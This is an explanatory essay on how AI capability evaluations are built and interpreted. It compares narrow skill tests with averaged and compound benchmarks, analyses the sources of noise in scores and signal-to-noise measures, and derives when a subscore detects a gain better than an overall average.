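# Signal, noise and interpretability in narrow capability evaluations and broad benchmarks

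## What makes a capability evaluation narrow or broad

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when given a fair chance to show it, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. Developers run these evaluations to compare versions of a model, while governments and outside researchers often run them to find out whether a model could help someone write malware or grow a pathogen. Some evaluations test a single skill. Others average over dozens of skills or set a task, such as fixing a faulty program, that needs many skills at once. A common view among evaluators is that narrow tests are better because their scores are less noisy, are easier to interpret, and show in finer detail how fast a capability improves. Whether that view is right depends a good deal on what "narrow" means, which not all evaluators define the same way.

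### From an answer to a score

Most of these tests evaluate large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A test consists of items, each a single question or task. The evaluator sends an item to the model and passes the response to a grader, which can be a few lines of code, a second model with a marking scheme, or a person. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, illustrates the parts of a test with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the correct one. The score is the share of items the model gets right. A test becomes a benchmark when many researchers adopt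 the same items and metric to compare results.

An item must be put into words before a model can process it. If the skill is adding two-digit numbers and the item is the pair 23 and 34, the evaluator could ask "What is 23 + 34?" or put worked examples before the question, and this choice can change the result considerably. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) count wording among the background conditions of a test, along with the rule that picks each next token and the software that cuts text into tokens. They define the model itself as only the mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into a score for every possible next token.

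Agents are models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools, which requires additional software. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software a harness or scaffold. The scaffold processes inputs, coordinates tool calls and returns the results, so the score reflects both the model and the scaffold. The guide also distinguishes a task from a trial, which is one attempt at the task, because an agent that passes on one trial may fail on the next.

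### What the score is evidence for

A score measures a model's performance on one set of items under one set of conditions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, notes that researchers often report such results as if they were general capabilities. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the two by defining a capability, roughly, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A model can therefore fail a test despite having the capability, for example because the prompt was poor. It can also give the right answer without using the capability being tested, as when a user tells it to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34.

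Evaluators try to close the gap between a model's measured performance and what it can do through elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators make these adjustments on one portion of the items and report the score on another. Otherwise, they may fit the prompt to the test.

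Two evaluators can agree on all of this and still disagree about what capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every reported score is an inference that assumes a theory of capability, which evaluators rarely state. They set out several candidate theories drawn from human testing.

The simplest measure of a capability is average performance, with every item counted equally. The underlying theory treats the observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages to zero. Nearly all published AI results rely on this theory. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) adds the condition that the average must stay clearly above a baseline when someone slightly rewords the questions.

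Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams for people, treats capability as a hidden quantity to be inferred from the answers. In the version with a single ability, the probability that a model gets an item right is σ(*aθ* − *b*), where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The parameter *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Two models with identical accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss different items.

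Cognitive diagnostic models describe capability as mastery of the skills on a list. The evaluator lists the skills and marks which ones each item requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. In the strict version, a model that has mastered every skill an item requires answers correctly except for an occasional slip, while a model that lacks any of them succeeds only by guessing or using a shortcut.

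Jo and Wilson applied these theories to the same results, from seven open models on eight small tasks with reworded items. Average performance and inferred ability mostly ranked the models alike. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm received a higher ability estimate for word categories, where the items were harder. The skill estimates also depended on which skills the analysis included. When it added world knowledge and let some skills depend on others, the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly, because missing knowledge could now explain some of the failures.

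If capability is just average performance on a set of items, "narrow" means little, because the score is an average over whatever the set contains. Calling an evaluation narrow presupposes skills that can be told apart. The term fits best with the theory that lists those skills, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to write the list and may get it wrong.

### Counting what can change the score

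From here on, a narrow evaluation means a test designed so that one skill accounts for most of the differences in score between models. Judging whether a test is narrow means counting the things that can change its score. Subject matter, format and length are poor guides to that count. A test that covers only chemistry may still require recall, arithmetic and reading diagrams, and a question with four options can require almost any skill. Sorting a thousand names alphabetically takes pages of output but requires little besides knowing the alphabet and keeping one's place, while 3 + 4 − 1 is a very short item that requires both addition and subtraction.

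How narrow an evaluation is depends on everything that affects the score, not just the skills it tests. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model may solve the problem but lose the point because of a misplaced bracket. Anything other than the intended skill that changes the score is a confound, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) finds that benchmarks often include demands their designers did not intend.

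A skill that items require does not make a test broader if all the models being tested have it equally. Nearly every item in an English-language test requires reading English, but if the models all read English equally well, reading cannot explain why one scores higher than another. Narrowness therefore depends on the test, its set-up and the group of models, so the same items can make a narrow test for one group and a broad test for another.

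Most benchmarks are not narrow by their designers' own definitions. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% define their target as a composite of several abilities and 36.5% as a single whole. They give navigating a two-dimensional map as an example of a single whole, and "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what the user wants and producing structured output, as an example of a composite. Even the map test would measure more than its definition covers if some models misread the map's notation.

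### Averaged benchmarks and compound tasks

A test can be broad because its items differ from one another, or because each item needs several skills. These two kinds of breadth need separate names because they have different remedies.

An averaged benchmark reports the mean over items that test different skills. GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2019, is an example. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, count two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. A compound task needs several skills within a single item. In SWE-bench Verified, as Anthropic describes it, an agent receives a bug report from a popular Python project and has to change the code so that the failing tests pass and no working test breaks. The agent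 must understand the report, find the right place in an unfamiliar codebase, work out a fix, write it, and operate its tools. The grader records a single pass or fail for the whole task.

A little arithmetic shows how differently the two behave. Take four skills, and suppose a model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. An averaged benchmark with equal numbers of items per skill gives 80%. A compound task that needs all four, with independent chances of success, gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Now raise one skill to 90%. The average goes up by 2.5 points whatever the level of the other skills. The compound score goes up by about 5 points, but it would have gone up by only 1.25 if the other three skills had stood at 50%. In an average, then, other skills can mask a gain by falling at the same time. In a compound task they determine how much of the gain becomes visible in the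 first place. (Real repairs are messier than this, since an agent can notice a mistake and go back.)

An evaluator can narrow an averaged benchmark largely by sorting its items by skill and reporting a subscore for each group. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability in these terms, as a stable pattern of performance over groups of items that share similar conditions. On this view, a single failed item does not count as a weakness, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused it. Sorting works only if each item in a group tests mostly one skill. Jo and Wilson point out that single questions in MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, may draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning together. Such a benchmark is broad both across and within its questions,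 so sorting them by school subject removes only part of the breadth.

To narrow a compound task, the evaluator has to change the task itself, because sorting is not enough. One way is to give the model the results of the steps that are not of interest. For the software repair, the evaluator might tell the agent which lines contain the fault and test only whether it can correct them. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, defines three success rates for a step. Natural capability is the model's ordinary success rate, intrinsic capability is its success rate when the evaluator correctly supplies the step's prerequisites, and resilience is its success rate when the supplied prerequisites are false.

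Official advice tends to treat benchmarks like GLUE and benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified the same way. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers identify the components of whatever they are measuring and measure each separately, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has adopted the recommendation in nearly the same words. Following it for GLUE is a matter of deciding how to report the scores, while for SWE-bench Verified it requires building a new test.

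### Unit tests and integration tests

Evaluators often explain the difference between narrow and broad evaluations by comparing them to unit tests and integration tests in software. A unit test checks one small function separately, while an integration test checks that the parts work together. When either fails, the programmer knows that something is wrong, but a failing unit test also gives a fair idea of where the fault is.

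*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), describes teams that run a large end-to-end benchmark on a coding agent, see the composite score move by a few points and have "no idea why it changed". Mullen and Gunderman recommend adding small behavioural tests, such as one that checks whether an agent calls its web search when a user asks about the weather. They compare these tests to integration tests in one passage and to unit-style checks in another. The two comparisons are more consistent than they sound, because the weather test is small compared with repairing a whole codebase and large compared with a single function. They want teams to use the small tests for quick iteration and the large benchmarks to evaluate the end result.

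The comparison has limits. A programmer can isolate a function because it has its own code, and can replace everything the function calls with dummies. Nobody can extract the arithmetic from a language model and run it alone, so the evaluator has to isolate a capability through the choice of items and what the prompt supplies. The weather test also checks what an agent does by default, which is a tendency, not a capability.

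### Three disputed cases

Three well-known tests have each passed for narrow in some hands and broad in others, and they make a fair trial of the definition.

GPQA is a graduate-level science test. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which domain experts score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. Most evaluators use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the ability to answer graduate-level science questions as its example of a single thing to measure, which makes a test like GPQA look narrow. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead uses Diamond to measure reasoning in general, because each question requires deep knowledge,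 multi-step reasoning and the integration of complex concepts. GPQA is narrow in format but broad in the number of things that can change the score, since it averages over three sciences and each question draws on several abilities. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) divides Diamond into 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions and suggests that the physics questions rely on mathematical steps while the others depend more on knowledge. The models in that study did well only in physics.

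How narrow an evaluation is can depend on which models are being compared. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems with hidden tests that check whether the model's function works. It is narrow compared with SWE-bench Verified, but a model still has to read an English description, devise a procedure and write it in valid Python. The score mixes all three skills when the models differ in all of them. Among models that read fluently and rarely make syntax errors, scores differ mostly because some models are better at devising the procedure, which makes HumanEval a narrower test for that group.

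The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is the hardest of the three to classify. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 as a set of puzzles on coloured grids, in which the solver infers a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that, despite its name, ARC tests only visuospatial reasoning, whereas serious inductive reasoning, as in science, almost always involves language. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examined the failures of models that take images as input on three datasets of ARC-style puzzles, and manual inspection traced about 80% of them to errors in perceiving the objects. When a strong model handled perception and a weaker one handled reasoning, the pair scored close to the strong model alone and far above the weaker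 model alone. For those models, one skill accounted for most of the difference in score, so by the definition the puzzles were a fairly narrow test, but of perception. The result may differ with another set-up. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which changing only how the software split the puzzles into tokens significantly raised language models' scores on ARC.

### The case for narrow tests

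The preference for well-defined tests is older than language models. From the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation compared their systems on shared data, with a fixed task and a neutral evaluator. In 2021 Raji and colleagues argued that the field had distorted this practice by treating benchmarks such as GLUE and the image collection ImageNet as measures of general progress in understanding language or vision, which they thought no finite dataset could measure. They considered the choice of tasks arbitrary. GLUE's designers had gathered 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing, so the benchmark didn't systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language. Raji and colleagues also cited Kiri Wagstaff's earlier objection to averaging across datasets, which was that 80% accuracy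 may be enough for classifying irises but not for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They wanted benchmarks to return to concrete, well-scoped tasks, and they recommended test suites that deliberately map out the types of item a system should handle.

They criticized the claim to generality. The current argument for narrow tests adds a claim about statistics and another about tracking progress over time. It has four steps, each of which depends on the one before.

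1. Fewer skills affect the score of a narrow test. The designer has removed the need for the other skills, supplied what they would have contributed, or held them constant.
2. Less of the variation in the score is then irrelevant. When two models score differently, part of the difference comes from the skill of interest and part from everything else, and with fewer other skills in play "everything else" should contribute less. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* starts from the same thought when it describes an ordinary benchmark score as a noisy aggregate over mixed samples.
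3. An evaluator can then attribute a change in the score to the skill. Jo and Wilson object to broad benchmarks that, when a score rises, nobody can tell which abilities have improved. If only one ability can move the score much, the question hardly arises.
4. Repeated testing then shows the skill's rate of improvement. Someone who gives the same addition test to every new release of a model can plot the scores by date and read the slope as the speed at which addition is getting better. On an averaged benchmark the same slope could come from steady gains in every skill or from one skill racing ahead while the rest stood still, and on a compound task it could come from the removal of a single bottleneck.

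## Signal and noise in a benchmark score

Narrowing a test removes only some of the noise in its score. Noise is how much a score varies when the skill being measured has not changed. The argument for narrow tests assumes that a score will be less noisy if fewer skills affect it, but much of the noise comes instead from the particular questions in the test, chance in the model's answers and training, mistakes in the answer key and, for agents, the computers that run the test.

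### Where the noise comes from

A test contains a small sample of the questions its designer could have written, and another equally good sample would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, this gap does not reliably show that the second model is better, because the number right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next.

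Most models can answer the same item differently each time, since the software picks each token partly at random. Wang splits the total variance of a score into the variance of the model's expected score between items and the variance of its answers to the same item. If the model answers each item once and the grader marks it right or wrong, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *N* the number of items. A model that gets half of HumanEval's 164 problems right therefore has a standard error of about 4 points. Two such models would have to differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Evaluators can detect much smaller differences by comparing the models item by item, so that a hard item counts against both, and by averaging over repeated answers. Wang estimates that the two steps together reduce the required difference to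 between 2 and 4 points.

That formula does not include breadth. Suppose a model scores 50% on two tests of 100 items. On the narrow test it has an even chance of getting each item right, while on the broad one it always gets the same half right and the other half wrong. The noise comes entirely from chance in the answers on the narrow test and entirely from the choice of items on the broad one, yet the standard error is 5 points for both. The source of the noise matters in practice because running the same test again averages out chance in the answers, whereas only new items reduce the noise from item choice.

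Chance in the answers is a particular problem for agents, because their early choices affect everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each combination ten times, and the best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make the model pick the most likely token every time, partly because the order in which hardware does its arithmetic can change the result slightly. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time.

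Repeated runs on the same tasks don't capture the noise that comes from the choice of tasks. That agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the ten runs, while the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The choice of tasks accounts for about half of the total variance.

Scores seem to vary less between runs when tasks are shorter. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that scores varied most between runs on complex tasks involving several applications and least on simple tasks within one. Complex tasks require more decisions, which give two runs more chances to diverge. Narrow tests have this advantage over compound tasks, but not over averaged benchmarks, whose items can all be short.

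Training is also random, so two models trained by the same method on the same text will score differently if they start from different random values. A single model's score also moves up and down as training proceeds. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tracked a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) over its last 30 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. This randomness matters to a developer choosing between two training methods, though not to someone choosing between two finished models.

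Wrong answer keys reduce the signal in a benchmark score because models lose points for correct answers. They do not make the score vary from run to run. On a test with two options per item, if a fifth of the keys are wrong at random, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 6.

A benchmark's answer key can contain errors even when the benchmark covers a single subject and experts wrote it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Their repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.958).

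The last source of noise is the computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting shut down any task that exceeded its specified allowance, even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, that figure fell to 0.5% and the model scored 6 points higher.

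Not all of those 6 points were noise. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra headroom mostly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks in ways that tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software libraries. As limits loosen, the advantage shifts from agents that write lean code to agents that use heavy tools, so the limit partly determines what the test measures.

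On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to set each task's time, processors and memory in version 4.0. Narrow and broad tests that grade only a written answer largely avoid the problem.

### Comparing signal with noise

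A noisy test can still be useful if the models' scores on it are far enough apart. Heineman and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, studied this in the context of choosing training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so developers train small models instead and assume that the best dataset for a small model will also be best for a large one. The researchers wanted to know on which benchmarks that assumption is safe.

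They defined two quantities for each benchmark:

- Signal is the largest difference in score between any two models of similar training cost, divided by the mean score of all the models.
- Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores.

The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. In one comparison, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had almost the same signal (0.054 and 0.056). But the noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA, so MMLU's ratio was more than twice as high.

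Noise between checkpoints can stand in for other kinds of training noise, which are expensive to measure. To check this, the team trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training text. Benchmarks with noisier scores across checkpoints also tended to have noisier scores within each set of models (*R*² of 0.82 and 0.86, respectively).

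The ratio was tested against decision accuracy, a measure from *DataDecide* (2025), a project that trained models of several sizes on each of 25 collections of text. Those collections make 300 pairs, and decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the same collection produces the higher score in both small and large models. Guessing would give 50%. In *DataDecide*, rankings at 150 million parameters matched those at one billion for about 80% of pairs.

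Heineman and colleagues used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how models of one billion parameters would rank. Across benchmarks, the accuracy of these predictions (decision accuracy) correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio at *R* = 0.791, but only weakly with signal or noise alone. A benchmark can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, were steady but close together, while scores on ARC Challenge were well spread but unsteady. A developer would have reason to distrust a ranking of small models on either benchmark.

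The correlation probably overstates somewhat how well the ratio predicts decision accuracy, because the researchers tried about twenty definitions of signal and kept the one that matched decision accuracy best. Two similar definitions, the relative standard deviation and the relative average gap between models, did nearly as well, so the result does not depend on a single formula. Several other definitions had almost no relationship with decision accuracy.

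Wang raises a more basic objection. Checkpoints all answer the same items, so differences between their scores don't measure noise from the choice of items. A benchmark could have very stable checkpoint scores and still rank the models differently if its designer had written other questions. Heineman and colleagues object to ordinary standard errors, which can be small even when a benchmark's score swings from checkpoint to checkpoint, as it does on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Both objections are correct. Wang accepts checkpoint noise as a guide when randomness in the models' answers adds more noise than the choice of items, and finds that it usually does when two models are compared item by item.

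Another definition of noise makes narrow tests do badly almost by construction. *A benchmark is a sensor* starts from Epoch AI's estimate of a model's general capability, which combines many benchmarks, and counts any scatter of a benchmark's scores around what that estimate predicts as noise. If a model is unusually good at arithmetic for its general level, an arithmetic test that detects this will look noisy, even though an evaluator who wants to track arithmetic would call the same deviation signal.

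### Whether narrower tests have better ratios

Heineman and colleagues' best evidence for smaller tests comes from subsets of large ones. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a test one at a time, starting with the highest. The top 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than the full exam, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. The researchers did the same with about 30,000 questions that a language model had written from Wikipedia articles using a method called AutoBencher. Six subtasks from that set had a higher ratio than the whole set and improved decision accuracy by 5 points.

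Part of this improvement may come from the selection itself. Choosing the subjects with the best ratios tends to produce a test with a good ratio, at least on the results used to choose them. Decision accuracy is a more independent check, but not a fully independent one, because Heineman and colleagues calculated the subjects' ratios at the one-billion-parameter scale, the same scale as the ranking that the small models had to predict. They don't mention testing the choice on separate models or items. The gain of 2.6 points is also only about eight of the 300 pairs.

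More importantly, the 16 subjects are not a narrow evaluation, because the researchers chose them for their ratios rather than for a shared skill, and the score is still an average over different subjects. The experiment supports dropping bad parts of a benchmark, not isolating a skill. Some of the dropped parts may have had bad answer keys. Earlier reviewers had found errors in at least 5% of questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence of a link between errors and low ratios.

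The same study also compared whole benchmarks, and here the simple case for narrowness runs into trouble. GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, tests a single subject. For models of one billion parameters it had a ratio of 1.2, against 10.0 for the average of all 30 benchmarks. TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers and mainly tests recall, had a ratio of 27.9. The comparison between GSM8K and the average changes direction with the size of the models:

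| Size of models | TriviaQA | GSM8K | 30-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 27.9 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.2 | 3.8 | 13.9 |
| 7 billion | 47.0 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| 13 billion | 60.4 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 32 billion | 27.2 | 6.6 | 2.9 |

(The first row compares models that differ only in their training text. The others compare openly available models of similar training cost, and those models differ in many ways.)

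GSM8K did badly with small models mostly because it was too hard for them. In the one-billion-parameter experiment, its decision accuracy using 150-million-parameter models was 46%, slightly worse than chance. Narrowing a test to problems that no model can solve yields almost no information about how the models differ.

The average probably looks worse than it should in the rows for 7 and 32 billion parameters, so those rows are weaker evidence for the narrow test than they appear. To find out how many checkpoints a noise estimate needs, Heineman and colleagues repeatedly drew 5 of the 30 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. For the 30-task average, the estimate was off by more than the noise itself in 17% of draws, which is also the chance that a draw includes any given checkpoint. A single outlying checkpoint would produce this pattern, and GSM8K did not show it. At 32 billion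 parameters, the average of the knowledge tests had a noise of 0.056, although none of the individual knowledge tests reported beside it exceeded 0.021. Averaging should not make scores noisier than their parts, so the cause may be a missing or faulty result.

TriviaQA's lead is harder to explain away, since it beats the average at every size. The most one can conclude is that a well-made test of one skill can have a far better ratio than a broad average when the models differ clearly in that skill. A narrow test that is too hard for them can have a far worse one. (How the number of items affects a subscore is a separate calculation, which comes later.)

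A smaller benchmark can be more reliable than a larger one. A random sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions, had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU. Scores on 300 ARC Easy questions were less noisy than scores on all 30,000 AutoBencher questions. Most of the benchmarks that the team sampled in this way benefited from more questions up to about 1,000, and some benefited little beyond that.

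### Changing the metric instead of the test

Heineman and colleagues often got a larger improvement by keeping all the items and scoring them with bits-per-byte instead of accuracy. Bits-per-byte measures how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer, so a small model's score can improve as it gets closer to a right answer, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

To calculate bits-per-byte, the evaluator gives the model the question followed by the correct answer, rather than asking it to write one. The evaluator then takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to that exact answer and divides it by the answer's length in bytes (a plain English letter takes one byte). Lower scores are better. Suppose the answer is ten bytes long and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024. That is 10 bits, or 1.0 bits per byte. If further training raises the probability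 to 1 in 32, the score falls to 0.5. The model might still write a wrong answer in both cases, so its accuracy would stay at zero even though its bits-per-byte had improved.

For models of one billion parameters, the change raised the ratio on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 2.0 to 41.8. On GSM8K it rose from 1.2 to 7.0, and on Minerva MATH, a harder mathematics test, from 1.9 to 88.6. Decision accuracy from models of 150 million parameters rose from 68% to 95% on MBPP and from 46% to 77% on GSM8K. On the full MMLU exam it rose by 3 points, slightly more than the gain from dropping 41 subjects. The new metric did not improve decision accuracy on the AutoBencher questions, whereas removing subtasks had raised it by 5 points. The ratio fell on a few benchmarks, such as the reading test DROP.

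The broad average also improved, from 10.0 to 31.5, and stayed well ahead of GSM8K. All-or-nothing marking caused much of the apparent noise in the narrow mathematics and code tests, but better marking did not put every narrow test ahead of the broad average.

Bits-per-byte has its own drawbacks. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and it rewards a model for assigning high probability to one particular wording, even though another correct solution might look quite different. A model can also assign high probability to a written proof without being able to produce it.

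Every decision-accuracy figure here has a more general limit, because Heineman and colleagues judged each benchmark by how well its ranking of small models predicted its own ranking of larger ones. A test that rewarded only tidy formatting could do very well by that standard if some training datasets reliably produced models with tidier formatting. Likewise, results on the 16 MMLU subjects predict rankings on those subjects, not on the whole exam. A high signal-to-noise ratio shows that a benchmark measures something consistently, but the evaluator still has to establish that it measures the intended skill.

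The models were also base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The decision-accuracy experiments used models with at most one billion parameters. It is unclear whether the same benchmarks would have the best signal-to-noise ratios for today's large assistants and agents.

### A narrow test with noisy labels

Some skills have no answer key and can only be scored against expert judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure one of these, the ability to tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. (TasteVal, a test of how well models choose experiments, is unrelated.) TASTE is still very noisy, despite its narrow purpose.

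A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see how reliable the resulting preferences were, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

At first the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. When only judgements made with strong confidence were kept, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. The combination of discussion and filtering by confidence worked, though the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

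The recorded discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A more careful answer key would not remove these last two kinds of disagreement, because competent people differ on what a good proposal is.

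Among confident judgements of proposals for the same question, requiring scores to differ by at least two points raised agreement further, from 68% to 83%, but reduced the number of pairs from 58 to 18. The team made up for some of this loss by also pairing proposals written for different questions. The finished test has 92 pairs, and the researchers' agreement with its labels is about 77%. That estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the team dropped to stop a few proposals from dominating the test.

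The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. With 92 pairs, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, so the test is weak evidence of which of them has better judgement. Halving the standard error would take about 370 independent pairs.

Even 5 points probably understates the uncertainty. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, some of which appear ten times, so one oddly written proposal can affect several results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova) argues that the usual formulas estimate uncertainty inadequately on small, specialised benchmarks, even without such overlap. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts their preferences.

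## When a score for one skill detects more than an average

Sorting a benchmark's items by skill produces more specific scores, but each score comes from fewer items and so has a larger standard error. Averaging all the items keeps the standard error small, but the skills that haven't changed dilute a gain in the one that has. Whether this dilution outweighs the smaller standard error depends on how many skills the benchmark covers and how many improve at the same time.

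### Fewer items or a diluted gain

Suppose a benchmark has *N* items split equally among *k* skills. A new model's subscores are *d* points higher than the old model's on *m* of those skills and the same on the rest. The total score, which averages over all the items, rises by only *md*/*k*.

If the model has the same chance *p* of answering any item correctly, the standard error of the total is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Call this *E*. A subscore uses only *N*/*k* items, so its standard error is √*k* times as large. Dividing each change by its own standard error puts the two on the same scale:

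- The total moves by *md*/(*kE*) standard errors.
- The subscore moves by *d*/(√*k* × *E*) standard errors.

The first quantity divided by the second is *m*/√*k*. The subscore is therefore more sensitive than the total when fewer than √*k* skills improve, and less sensitive when more do.

If a benchmark has 1,000 items split evenly among 10 skills, and a model gets half the items in each skill right, the total score has a standard error of 1.6 points and each subscore has one of 5 points. When one skill improves by 10 points, its subscore rises by two standard errors, but the total rises by only 1 point, which is less than one standard error. When all ten skills improve by 10 points, each subscore again rises by two standard errors, while the total rises by more than six. The total becomes more sensitive than a single improved skill's subscore when the number of skills improving by the same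 amount exceeds the square root of 10, or about 3.2, so at least four skills must improve.

Dividing a benchmark into more skills reduces the share of them that must improve for the total to detect a gain as well as a single skill's score does. That share is half with four skills and a tenth with 100. If MMLU's 57 subjects were equal in size, a gain shared by eight of them would show up more clearly in the total than in any one subject's score.

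An evaluator who writes 1,000 items for one skill, instead of using a slice of a larger test, gets both the small standard error and the undiluted gain. A 10-point improvement then moves the score by more than six standard errors, regardless of changes in the other skills. The broad total can match that only if all ten skills improve. A shorter dedicated test can still equal the sensitivity of the total with *N*(*m*/*k*)² items, which is 10 if one skill in ten improves and 250 if five do. The claim that narrow tests are less noisy is much easier to defend for dedicated tests of adequate length than for subscores, although tracking ten skills at 1,000 items each takes 10,000 items.

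### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that each item tests one skill, that chance errors on different items are independent, and that all the gains are equal. It doesn't apply to compound tasks.

The same comparison works when skills gain unequal amounts, because the total depends only on the sum of the gains. If one skill gains 10 points and the other nine gain 3 each, the total rises by 3.7 points, or 2.3 standard errors, slightly more than the subscore's 2.0. If one skill gains 10 points and another loses 10, the total doesn't change.

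The example also treats the old model's score as known exactly. In practice both scores have errors, and if those are independent the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. The ratio *m*/√*k* stays the same, but the subscore's two standard errors shrink to 1.4, which would not pass the usual 5% test. A hundred items per skill is not many, then, even for a gain as large as 10 points. (Comparing the models item by item recovers some of the loss, as Wang found for HumanEval.)

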